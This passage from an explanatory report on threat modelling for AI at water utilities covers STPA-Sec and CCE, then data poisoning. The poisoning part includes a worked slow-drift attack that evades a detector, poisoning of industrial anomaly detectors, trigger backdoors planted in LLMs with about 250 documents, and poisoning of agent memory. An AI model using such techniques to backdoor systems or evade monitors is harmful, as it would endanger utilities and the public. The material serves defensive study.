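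OWASP's lists serve as checklists for the same systems. In December 2025, OWASP published a top ten for agentic applications, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Its development-time guidance covers attacks that begin before an agent goes into service. An attacker might plant a hidden behaviour during training or alter the standing instructions that shape how the agent acts. Connectors to outside tools may contain passwords written into their code, and an attacker could also corrupt the templates the agent uses to make plans. OWASP recommends keeping the standing instructions under version control and having different people write, review and deploy them. It also advises protecting the plan templates from alteration and checking each plan against policy before the agent carries it out.

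Other lists group threats differently. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than thirty attack techniques on language-model agents into input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. It puts poisoning of retrieved documents under system and privacy attacks but other poisoning under model compromise. OWASP, however, wants operators to protect both kinds of data in the same way. A team that merges several lists will therefore count some threats twice. It is easier to work from one list and use a second to check for gaps.

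### A test of MAESTRO on a working agent

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. The agent captured network traffic, measured its performance and looked for signs of attack. A language model helped interpret the results and suggest responses, which appeared on a dashboard.

The researchers identified ten threats and rated each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry it out). They multiplied the three ratings to get a score out of 27. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, got the maximum score. Three threats scored 18, four scored 12 and two scored 9. The formula treats "high" as three times "low", though the ratings are only judgements. The scores also did little to narrow the list, because in one of the paper's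 worked examples a score of 9 is described as high priority, and no threat scored lower.

In their first test, for resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack five times at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every seven to eight seconds, but during the attack it updated about every 13 seconds. (One passage gives an increase of "about 13 times", which does not fit the other figures.) The agent kept working, but its information was several seconds older.

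For the second test, the researchers added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. Part of the agent used this file to decide how long to capture traffic when something looked wrong. It chose a reasonable length, such as 34 seconds, when the history was clean, but the false records led it to choose much longer captures, which produced very large files and slowed detection. The paper does not give the new capture time, so the size of the effect is unclear. An attacker would also first need to obtain write access to the history file.

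This result conflicts with the researchers' scoring. They filed the test under knowledge-base poisoning, which they had rated hard to exploit and given one of the two lowest scores. After the test, they described the attack as low-effort and high-impact. A team following the ranking would have left this threat until near the end.

Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents because it assumes a fixed system and does not model how agents reason. But they did not run a STRIDE analysis for comparison, and both attacks fit its categories, one as denial of service and the other as tampering. The layers may still have helped them see that the false history caused an overload. An analyst who examined only the history file might have recorded the tampering and missed the slowdown.

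The evidence has other limits. The agent ran on a single machine, so the study shows little about several agents working together. The researchers did not measure whether their proposed defences would have stopped either attack. The agent also monitored ordinary network traffic, not plant equipment, and plant operators would want to know whether heavy traffic capture delays messages between controllers.

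### Where the part-by-part approach falls short

This approach makes a team look at dull connections. The weather feed might never come up in an open discussion, but here the team asks the same three questions about it as about every other flow. A different team can also repeat the exercise after a change and compare the results, if both teams classify threats the same way. Consistent classification is hard. Even within the study by Zambare and colleagues, two tables place four of the same ten threats in different MAESTRO layers. Studies of how many threats analysts miss are another reason not to treat a completed checklist as complete coverage.

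Harm can also arise when every part works as designed. Suppose the forecasting model correctly predicts a quiet night and proposes running one pump. A contractor with a grudge uses his own account to book routine maintenance on the standby pump for the same night. The running pump then trips, and the town loses pressure. Nobody has posed as someone else, altered data or exceeded their permissions, and a log records the booking, so a review that questions each part separately can find nothing wrong.

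A fair defence of STRIDE is that the diagram was too small. If it had included the maintenance system, a careful analyst would have asked what an authorised contractor could do with a booking. The same defence applies to AI systems that different departments bought separately. But the analyst still has to think of the combination, and STRIDE's six categories give little help with that. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts.

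The categories also don't account for physical consequences. Tampering with a flow reading falls into the same category whether the reading goes into an annual report or determines which pumps run tonight. A team can add a column for physical effects and ask a process engineer to fill it in, as many defenders of the method would recommend. The data-flow diagram doesn't show how long the reservoir would last or how quickly pressure would fall, so the engineer then has to work these out, whereas methods that begin with the harm do this work first.

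The list of threats can also get long. The 46 questions came from a diagram with one model and no agent, and a single question can produce several threats. Zambare and colleagues cite a STRIDE analysis of a car's infotainment system that found 34 threats. A small utility may have one engineer to deal with every threat on its list. Defenders of STRIDE reply that it is for finding threats, and that teams can rank them separately using scores or the evidence grades in ATLAS.

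Filtering threats by evidence grade is risky for a plant. The grades help a bank decide which attacks on its chatbot to deal with first, because attackers have tried many of them. Without comparable cases from working plants, a utility that kept only the techniques seen in real incidents could discard the attack paths that matter most to it. The grades are safer for choosing between threats that would do similar damage, but the team has to judge that damage by asking an engineer how each threat would affect the water.

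## How do you find threats by starting from the physical harm?

A team can also ask the process engineer first, agree on the physical results it can't accept, such as a town without water, and work backwards to the commands, data and people that could cause them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this for accidents, and its extension STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed a related method that addresses sabotage. The international standard IEC 62443-3-2 combines a judgement of harm with a map of the network.

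### From losses to commands

Many older safety methods look for a part that fails and trace the failures that follow. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident can happen even though every part worked, because nothing kept the system within safe bounds. An analyst using STPA therefore examines commands as well as breakdowns, in four steps.

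Suppose a pump fills a tank on a hill, and the tank supplies a town by gravity. An AI model advises the operator when to run the pump. It mostly recommends hours at night, when electricity is cheaper.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, which for this town might be illness, an interrupted water supply and damaged equipment. It then lists the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Three are enough for this example: the tank holds too little water for the town, the tank overflows, or the pressure in the pipe from the pump exceeds what the pipe can withstand. A heatwave is not a hazard because the utility can't control the weather, and neither is a faulty level sensor, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards so that people can review the list.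 Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the tank must always hold enough water for the town".

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram that places each controller, which can be a person or a program, above whatever it directs. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. At the pumping station, the AI advises the operator, the operator uses the supervisory software, and the software starts and stops the pump. All three receive the tank level as feedback. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what is happening, which can be wrong. For example, the operator may believe the tank is filling when it is emptying.

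Unlike a data-flow diagram, a control structure shows who can direct what and the information they have when they do. Drawing one can immediately expose problems such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

An AI that only advises has no authority over the operator, so its recommendation is technically information, not a command. Analysing it as a command is still useful because the operator will usually follow it. According to the *STPA Handbook*, confusing the two rarely changes the results much, since the last step of STPA also covers missing, late and false information.

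### Four ways to give bad advice about a pump

In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. A command can be unsafe because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or holds it for too long or too short a time. The table applies these four types to the AI's recommendation to run the pump.

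| Type | Unsafe recommendation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The AI does not recommend running the pump when the tank is low and the morning peak is near | Too little water |
| Given | The AI recommends running the pump when the tank is full | Overflow |
| Mistimed | The AI recommends starting the pump before the operator has reopened the valve beyond it | Excessive pressure |
| Wrong length of time | The AI recommends stopping after one hour when the tank needs four hours to refill | Too little water |

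Leveson and Thomas claim that no fifth type exists, but a type can have several versions. For instance, if the AI also recommends a pump speed, the team has to consider both speeds that are too high and speeds that are too low.

Every entry needs to state the situation in which the recommendation is unsafe, because "the AI recommends running the pump" is harmless on most nights. That situation must be the true state of the plant. "The AI recommends running the pump when it wrongly estimates that the tank is low" mixes the unsafe recommendation with one of its causes, so the team may overlook the other causes.

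The team keeps an entry on its list even when a safeguard already exists. If the tank has an overflow alarm, the overflow stays on the list because the alarm might fail or an attacker might silence it. STPA is a worst-case method, so the team does not debate at this stage whether the operator would probably notice.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The AI might fail to recommend pumping because its server has lost power, because its designers gave too much weight to the price of electricity, or because it has received an old reading that shows a full tank. In a second group of scenarios, the AI gives good advice but it isn't carried out. For example, the AI recommends pumping and the operator agrees, but the start command never reaches the pump.

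Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, in 2013. The first three steps stay the same, but in the fourth the analyst also asks whether someone could cause each scenario on purpose. An attacker could change how the AI weighs the price of electricity, send it a false tank level or block the start command. Because the physical result is the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack, the team can use one analysis for both, and the safety engineers don't have to start again.

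Writing scenarios is the least mechanical part of the work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### A threat with no broken component

Suppose the electricity company pays the utility for the right to stop the pump remotely, for up to three hours, whenever the grid is short of power. To save money, the AI lets the tank run down during the evening and plans to refill it between midnight and six. A disgruntled employee at the electricity company knows this and orders a three-hour stop at midnight. By six the tank has received only half the water it needed, and it runs dry during the morning peak.

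The level sensor was accurate, the AI found the cheapest schedule, and the operator followed it. The stop command came from an authorised account and lasted no longer than the contract allowed. As with the maintenance booking in the previous section, a part-by-part review could find nothing wrong. The control structure, however, shows that two controllers direct the same pump and neither receives the other's plans. The missing constraint is that nobody may stop the pump remotely while the tank holds less water than the town will need before the tank can refill.

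*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a control loop whose components all work properly can still produce an unsafe control action, because of the state of the system and its surroundings. Similarly, the tampered grid assistant imagined by Thapa and colleagues recommends a switching action that may not compromise any single component but can put more stress on neighbouring systems.

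A team using STPA will also miss the midnight attack if it leaves the electricity company off the diagram, but STPA gives the team a reason to ask who else can stop the pump.

### Removing the consequence

Idaho National Laboratory's method is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to assume that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the process and has the necessary equipment and expertise. Teams then avoid a long argument about whether anyone would get that far. The assumption is also more apt now that AI is making plant knowledge easier to acquire.

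CCE has four phases:

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team sets a threshold for serious damage, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. It lists events that would cross the threshold, including past accidents and natural disasters, and removes those that nobody could cause by digital means. It then scores the rest by their impact.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** For each of the worst events, the team collects documents on the equipment, software, maintenance and suppliers involved. It looks for places where the organisation trusts something that nobody has verified.
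3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack as a saboteur would. It records the access the attacker needs, the equipment and settings to change, and the easiest place to obtain each necessary document.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team tries to make the event impossible to cause by digital means. Where it can't, it looks for ways to detect the attack, contain it or recover faster.

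In the second phase at the pumping station, the team would probably question the operator's trust in the AI supplier's updates. In the third, it might discover that the supplier's customer portal shows when the tank is usually lowest. Freeman and colleagues also want the team to plan how to protect its documents before anyone starts collecting them.

CCE differs most from ordinary security work in its last phase. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. Their solution is a separate float switch in the tank that physically cuts power to the pump when the liquid gets too high. An attacker who took over the AI, the operator's screen and the controller still couldn't overfill the tank without going to it in person. Freeman and colleagues call such a measure a protection, and use "mitigation" for measures that only make an attack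 harder, easier to detect or easier to recover from.

The float switch prevents one consequence, but it would not have helped in the midnight attack, where the danger was an empty tank. A second switch could start the pump automatically when the level is low, but it might also start the pump while someone is repairing it. Freeman and colleagues warn that design changes can introduce new risks and call for a cost-benefit review before the organisation makes any changes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* applies similar thinking more widely to identify engineering changes that limit or eliminate what a sophisticated attacker could achieve.

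### Zones, conduits and the supplier's cloud

Part 3-2 of *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers risk assessment. The operator first defines the boundaries of the system it wants to assess and estimates the worst result of a compromise. It then divides the system into zones, which IEC describes as groupings of assets based on risk. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. Safety equipment normally gets its own zone, and so do wireless devices and laptops that engineers connect only for maintenance.

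If the initial risk is higher than the organisation will tolerate, the operator assesses each zone and conduit in detail. It lists threats and weaknesses, estimates likelihood and impact, and sets a target security level, which is the amount of protection that zone or conduit needs. A companion standard defines capability levels for the protection equipment can provide, so the operator can compare a product's level with the target. Managers with authority over the process then review and approve the results.

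Suppose the pump adviser runs in its supplier's cloud. The cloud is then what IEC calls an "external network", meaning one that connects to the assessed system without being part of it. The equipment that connects through it belongs in a separate zone, and the link is a conduit with its own target level.

An operator can follow this procedure and still underestimate the risk from the AI. If the perimeter excludes the supplier's servers, the team may specify strong encryption for the link without asking what happens if the service sends bad advice. The target for the link should therefore depend on what a false recommendation could do to the town's water. Encryption alone can't meet that target, so the operator also needs contract terms for the supplier and checks on the advice.

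The zone drawing also has no conduit for an operator who types the recommendation into the supervisory software, so the analyst has to add that step by hand.

### Which threat comes first?

Risk assessments commonly combine likelihood with consequence, either by multiplying numbers or by looking up a cell in a grid. IEC's example grids range from three by three to five by five. Multiplication works well when both numbers are reasonably reliable. The figures below describe two invented threats to the pumping station.

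| Threat | Likelihood in a year | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware disables the pump adviser, and staff plan by hand for two days | 1 in 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| An attacker uses false advice to drain the tank (low estimate) | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| The same attack (high estimate) | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |

The ransomware is ten times as important as the drained tank on the low estimate, but only a tenth as important on the high estimate. The two threats are equally important at a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, and nobody has the data to show whether the true likelihood is higher or lower. The factors IEC lists for estimating likelihood include the attacker's motivation and ability and the history of similar threats, but there is almost no history of attacks on operational AI.

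If the team ranks by consequence first, the drained tank ranks highest under either estimate. The first phase of CCE takes this approach, and STPA allows it too, because every unsafe control action is linked to a loss that the team can rank.

There are two good objections to ranking threats by consequence. A small utility could spend its whole budget on an unlikely disaster while ordinary ransomware shuts down its office every other year. Damage estimates can also be wrong, and people who vividly imagine a catastrophe may overstate it. CCE partly answers the first objection by bringing back the difficulty of the attack, and evidence that attackers are already interested, when the team chooses between countermeasures. That seems a better stage to consider likelihood. A team can reasonably use a rough guess about an attacker to decide which of two similar dangers to fix first, but the guess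 is too weak to justify removing a disaster from the list.

Consequence scores need checking too. Freeman and colleagues score six criteria as 0, 1, 3 or 5 and multiply each score by a weight. In their example, the area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3, confidence in the restored system and safety each have 2, and cost has 1, so the maximum is 70 points. They give 38 points, or 54%, to a real accident in which a power plant lost its control system, the oil pumps did not start and a steam turbine was wrecked, at a cost of $42 million.

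A hypothetical attack that kills several people in one small town but is cheap and quick to put right gets 5 for safety and 1 for everything else. That makes 22 points, or 31%, far below the wrecked turbine. Raising the weight for safety to 3, normally the highest in this scheme, brings the turbine to 52% and the fatal attack to 36%, so the order stays the same. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to adapt the criteria and weights, which their electricity experts chose as examples. A water utility should go further and keep on its shortlist any event that could kill someone, whatever its score.

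### What researchers have done with STPA and AI

Most recent published work applies STPA to AI models in general. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats people, teams, programs and language-model agents as possible controllers. According to the paper, STPA can also reveal causes of loss that still need attention in systems already in service. A utility could therefore still benefit from applying it to a pump adviser installed two years ago.

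*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives two constraints from a hazard in which an AI model outgrows its safeguards. First, safeguards and oversight must always match the model's actual capability and autonomy. Second, if the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the pump adviser, that would mean a new review before the supplier lets it start the pump itself.

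A safeguard can also create danger. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which uses language models to support an STPA of machine-learning software, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. At the pumping station, a filter that rejects unusual advice could block a correct recommendation to pump at noon during a large fire. Analysts therefore repeat the analysis with each new safeguard added to the diagram.

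These papers show that analysts can use STPA to describe AI systems and turn concerns about them into specific requirements. They are weaker evidence that it would work at a water or power company, where analysts also have to model tanks, valves and operator fatigue. The requirements also don't show how many threats the analysts missed.

### What it costs, and how to combine the approaches

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Ten control actions produce forty questions, which then have to be reconsidered for different conditions, such as a quiet night or a fire. CCE needs engineers and security specialists to work together, and senior managers who will release people and documents. The people who know how long the tank lasts often run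 the plant, so getting their time may be harder than getting funding.

Outside help goes mainly to the most important organisations. Idaho National Laboratory offers its most intensive engagements to those that are highly critical to national security (*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, 2021). Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes the method as support for utilities in general, but a small utility will probably have to run a reduced version itself.

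Such a utility can use the harm-first methods to decide where the part-by-part work is worth doing. The engineer and the operators agree on three or four unacceptable events and draw the control structure behind each. They list the unsafe control actions and mark the data and commands involved. The security specialist then asks the STRIDE questions about those connections only, and uses the MITRE catalogues to work out how an attacker would carry out each step. The utility can set target levels for the zones and conduits based on the worst event each could cause.

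The shortcut may miss threats that don't pass through a command. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting concerns such as confidentiality and giving too little guidance on security concepts, and it proposes adding data flows to the analysis. Leveson and Thomas allow a leak of sensitive information to count as a loss, but the team has to think to list it. A quick part-by-part check of the rest of the diagram is a sensible precaution. If it turns up a threat that matches none of the listed hazards, the threat may be minor, or the team may have forgotten a hazard.

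The supplier's portal shows why both kinds of work are needed. A security specialist checking for information disclosure would find that outsiders can see the tank's level, and might rate this as minor. The process engineer knows that an attacker could use the level at midnight to work out exactly when to stop the pump.

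## How does poisoned data change what the AI does?

Data poisoning lets an attacker tamper, weeks or months ahead, with data that a model learns from, looks up or keeps in memory, whereas the midnight attack on the hill-town tank needed someone to act at the right hour. Falsified live readings mislead a model only while they continue, but poisoned data can keep causing bad answers to correct readings until someone removes the data or retrains the model.

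### The path from sensor to memory

Suppose that besides the pump adviser, the utility has an AI detector that warns of unusual readings and a maintenance assistant built on a language model. The tank's level sensor sends readings to the supervisory software, which records them in the historian. An engineer exports the readings and labels the periods when something was wrong. The supplier trains the adviser and the detector on this export, then retrains both every month on newer readings. The assistant looks up manuals in a document store and saves notes in a memory for later use.

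| Point on the path | Who can write there | What tampering could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Anyone who can reach the sensor or its cable | False readings that every later system accepts as measurements |
| Historian | Plant software, administrators, any account with write access | Altered history, such as past summers with too little demand |
| Labels | Engineers, operators, outside contractors | Faults or attacks recorded as normal operation |
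| Training | The supplier's developers, or an intruder in their systems | Poor performance or a hidden behaviour in the finished model |
| Retraining | Anyone who can influence the live readings | A gradual change in behaviour, without access to the supplier |
| Document store | Staff, contractors and equipment makers who add files | Wrong limits or procedures in the assistant's answers |
| Agent memory | The assistant, using whatever it has read | False notes that affect its work weeks later |

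An attacker may be able to poison a model without touching its training files. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that readings from an attack can enter the archive as normal operation if labels are missing or someone records the wrong start and end times. A detector trained on that archive learns to treat the attack as normal. A utility recovering from an intrusion should therefore mark the data from the affected hours before anyone trains a model on it.

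### What the attacker can make the model do

General degradation makes a model worse overall. If an attacker scrambles a year of demand readings, the pump adviser's schedules will be poor on most nights. Operators will probably notice and stop using the adviser, which may be all the attacker wants.

A targeted error affects only one kind of situation. An attacker could lower the archived readings from hot weekday mornings, so that the adviser works well for most of the year but leaves the tank too empty in a heatwave. The adviser's average accuracy would barely change, because few mornings are that hot.

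A backdoor is an error that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker plants during training and can supply later. For example, the adviser might recommend stopping the pump whenever the outlet pressure reads exactly 41.37 three times in a row. A tester might think to test the adviser on hot-morning data but has almost no chance of guessing that number.

Innocent causes can produce some of the same symptoms as poisoned data. The model may drift because the town has grown, or the data may be poor because a sensor has stuck or an export has shifted every reading by an hour. An investigator can rarely identify the cause from the model's output alone, so other records are needed. A new housing estate would be evidence of drift, a failed calibration check would be evidence of a faulty sensor, and a mismatch between the historian and the controller's log would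 suggest tampering.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, offers the rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be poisoning. That may be true when attackers are in a hurry, but a patient attacker can poison the data slowly enough for the changes to look like drift.

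### A detector that keeps relearning what is normal

Suppose the detector checks the tank's level at midnight. It keeps a baseline, *m*, which is its current estimate of the normal level, and sounds an alarm if the new reading, *x*, differs from *m* by more than a tolerance, *T*. It then moves the baseline a little towards the reading:

new *m* = (1 − *a*) × *m* + *a* × *x*

The number *a* sets how quickly the detector adapts. In this example, *a* is 0.1, *T* is 5 percentage points, and the baseline starts at 60% full. An attacker who controls the level sensor wants the detector to accept a false reading of 75%, which would lead the adviser to recommend leaving the pump off. If the attacker sent that reading on the first night, it would set off the alarm because it is 15 points above the baseline.

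The attacker instead reports 65%, exactly at the alarm limit. The baseline rises by *a* × *T*, or 0.5 points, to 60.5%. The next night the attacker can report 65.5%, and so on.

| Night | Baseline before the reading | False reading | Gap from moving baseline | Gap from original 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
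| 20 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| 21 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

After 20 updates, the baseline has moved 10 points without an alarm, and on night 21 the detector accepts a reading of 75%. Removing readings that raised an alarm from the data before each retraining would not have helped, because none did. Halving *a* would double the length of the attack to 40 nights, but the detector would also take twice as long to adapt to a legitimate change.

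A fixed reference exposes the attack because the attacker's readings can't change it. If the detector also compared each reading with the original 60%, using the same tolerance, it would sound an alarm on the second night. With a looser tolerance of 8 points, to allow for seasonal changes, it would still do so on the eighth night. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of gradual drift, uses the same idea in one of its detectors. That detector keeps a moving average of its prediction errors but compares them with a baseline from before the drift began.

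However, a fixed reference also triggers an alarm when the utility deliberately starts keeping the tank fuller. Someone then has to find out why the level changed and set a new reference. If the operator resets the reference automatically after every alarm, it becomes a moving baseline again.

### Kravchik's experiments on a water testbed

Real detectors monitor many measurements at once, which makes them harder to shift with poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could still shift one, using data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 51 sensor and equipment values every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

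The researchers' detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error that persists sets off an alarm. The researchers retrained it repeatedly on new readings that had raised no alarm. They assumed an attacker who could falsify one sensor and knew everything about the detector. The controller received the same false values as the detector, so the attacker could not send one of them readings for a normal tank and the other readings for a full one.

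The simpler of their two methods starts with a normal stretch of readings and moves it halfway towards the readings planned for the final attack. If the detector raises an alarm, the method tries a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the altered stretch to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from the altered readings. The other method calculates how each change to the poison would alter the trained network.

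The team tried to hide seven attacks on water tanks. In one of them, a level sensor falsely reports that the water is rising by one millimetre per second, so the controller lets the tank run low, which may damage a pump. When the detector examined readings in sequences of two, the simpler method hid all seven attacks, using between one and 11 poisoned stretches. With sequences of 30, it hid six, using between five and 39, while the calculated method hid only four.

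In these results, an attacker who controlled one sensor could retrain a plant's detector to ignore a planned attack. But many of the attacks needed more poisoned data than the detector was originally trained on, and normal changes at a plant could undo the poisoning before it was finished. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik, 2020), an earlier version of the study, emphasised this difficulty and suggested that these detectors resist poisoning better than malware detectors or image classifiers do.

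The researchers also found some simple defences. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT they could cut it to a quarter of its default without adding false alarms. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder but slightly reduced accuracy. In one test on artificial signals, the most effective defence was running two detectors with different sequence lengths. The attacker needed eight poisoned stretches to defeat one detector, five to defeat the other, and 62 to defeat both together.

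In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) then relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows everything. They used poison designed for an autoencoder against a different type of neural network, again on artificial signals. The poison did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations, although it weakened the warning signal.

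The researchers also moved from recorded data to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to false readings. The controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones immediately triggered safety alarms and a shutdown. The recorded SWaT data can't react in this way, so the success rates on it probably overstate what an attacker could achieve at a working plant.

### What the 2026 studies add

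The attacker in Kravchik's study had to get every false reading past the detector, whereas Ozbek and colleagues studied one who can put data straight into the training archive. They added real attack readings, labelled as normal, to clean SWaT data and trained 11 kinds of detector on the result. The added readings equalled between 1% and 10% of the clean training data. At 1%, that is about 2,800 readings, or less than an hour of operation at SWaT's recording rate.

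Each detector has an F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are genuine with the share of attack readings it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table shows four of the 11 detectors.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 | Attack data missed with clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
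| Local outlier factor | Compares it with its nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Principal component analysis | Compares it with the main patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | Sees how easily random splits separate it | 0.73 | 0.00 | 42% |

The most accurate detectors were among the most fragile. At 1% contamination, the LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44 and the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40. A utility that chose its detector by accuracy on clean data would probably pick one of these. The isolation forest did not get worse, but it missed 42% of the attack data even before contamination, so its stability is a weak reason to choose it.

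The size of the collapse may partly reflect how the researchers divided the data. For all but one of the detectors, they split individual readings at random between training and testing, so an attack reading in the test could have a nearly identical one, taken a second earlier, in the poisoned training data. This would most hurt methods that look for close neighbours. The test is a fair model of an attacker who repeats the same attack, but not of one who tries something new.

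The detectors that stayed stable may not withstand a targeted attack, because Ozbek and colleagues did not design their poison to defeat any particular detector. They cite earlier work in which specially designed poison did distort detectors based on principal component analysis. They also found that random noise in stored readings did little damage, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker shifted the readings consistently in one direction.

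Poisoning can also affect the controller if engineers design it from collected data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a way to alter this data that makes the resulting control loop seriously unstable but leaves the data's anomaly score unchanged. The score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading lies from the average, accounting for how the measurements normally vary together. The NSA recommends running anomaly detection on training data and removing suspicious points. This helps against careless tampering, but an attacker who knows the test can design data to pass it.

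### Backdoors from about 250 documents

The maintenance assistant depends on a language model that its supplier, or another company, trained on an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested how many poisoned documents such a model needs to learn a backdoor. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

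The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The intended backdoor was harmless and would make a model write nonsense after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

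Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison. The absolute number also mattered more when they fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked. This part of the study is the most relevant to plants because a supplier might fine-tune an assistant on utilities' maintenance records.

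The finding also weakens the case for NSA's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues found that mixing in more clean data did not reliably prevent a backdoor, although further training on only clean data slowly weakened one.

The study used no plant data, and its figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to a model that forecasts demand from numerical readings. Nonsense text is easy to notice. A backdoor that makes an assistant give a plausible but wrong valve setting for one type of pump might need more or fewer documents, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. An attacker would still have to get the trigger into the assistant's input at the right moment,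 perhaps in a fault report.

### Poison in documents and memory

An attacker who can edit the document store can change the assistant's answers without training a model. If someone changes the maximum pressure in a pump manual from 6 bar to 9, the assistant can repeat the wrong figure the next time an engineer asks. Once staff find the altered file and restore the original, the assistant's later answers will draw on the correct figure.

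Poisoned data is harder to remove once the assistant has saved it to memory. Suppose the assistant finds a false comment in the historian that the tank's sensor reads ten points low, and saves a note about it. Deleting the comment leaves the note in place. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an agent can save corrupted input from its tools this way during normal operation. Zambare and colleagues' false history records had a similar effect on their network-monitoring agent.

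*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into writing, retrieval and use. The agent has to save the false information, find it again when a relevant question comes up, and act on it. A defender can intervene at each step, for instance by refusing to save notes from unapproved sources, showing where a retrieved note came from, or checking the resulting advice against a live measurement. The saved note may be a summary that shares no wording with the original, so searching the memory for the attacker's text may find nothing.

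Published success rates measure different things. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues used a manipulated document to get assistants to save a false memory, which worked in up to 99.8% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That figure measures only whether the memory was saved, and the memories were about the assistant's user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of about 50%. Agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to poison, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. An agent that saves less is not necessarily safe, as *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks designed to get through the filters that decide what an agent remembers.

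None of these experiments involved a plant. They are good evidence that an attack stored in memory can take effect on a later day, but weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against an assistant with a utility's own notes and permissions.

### Which defences hold up

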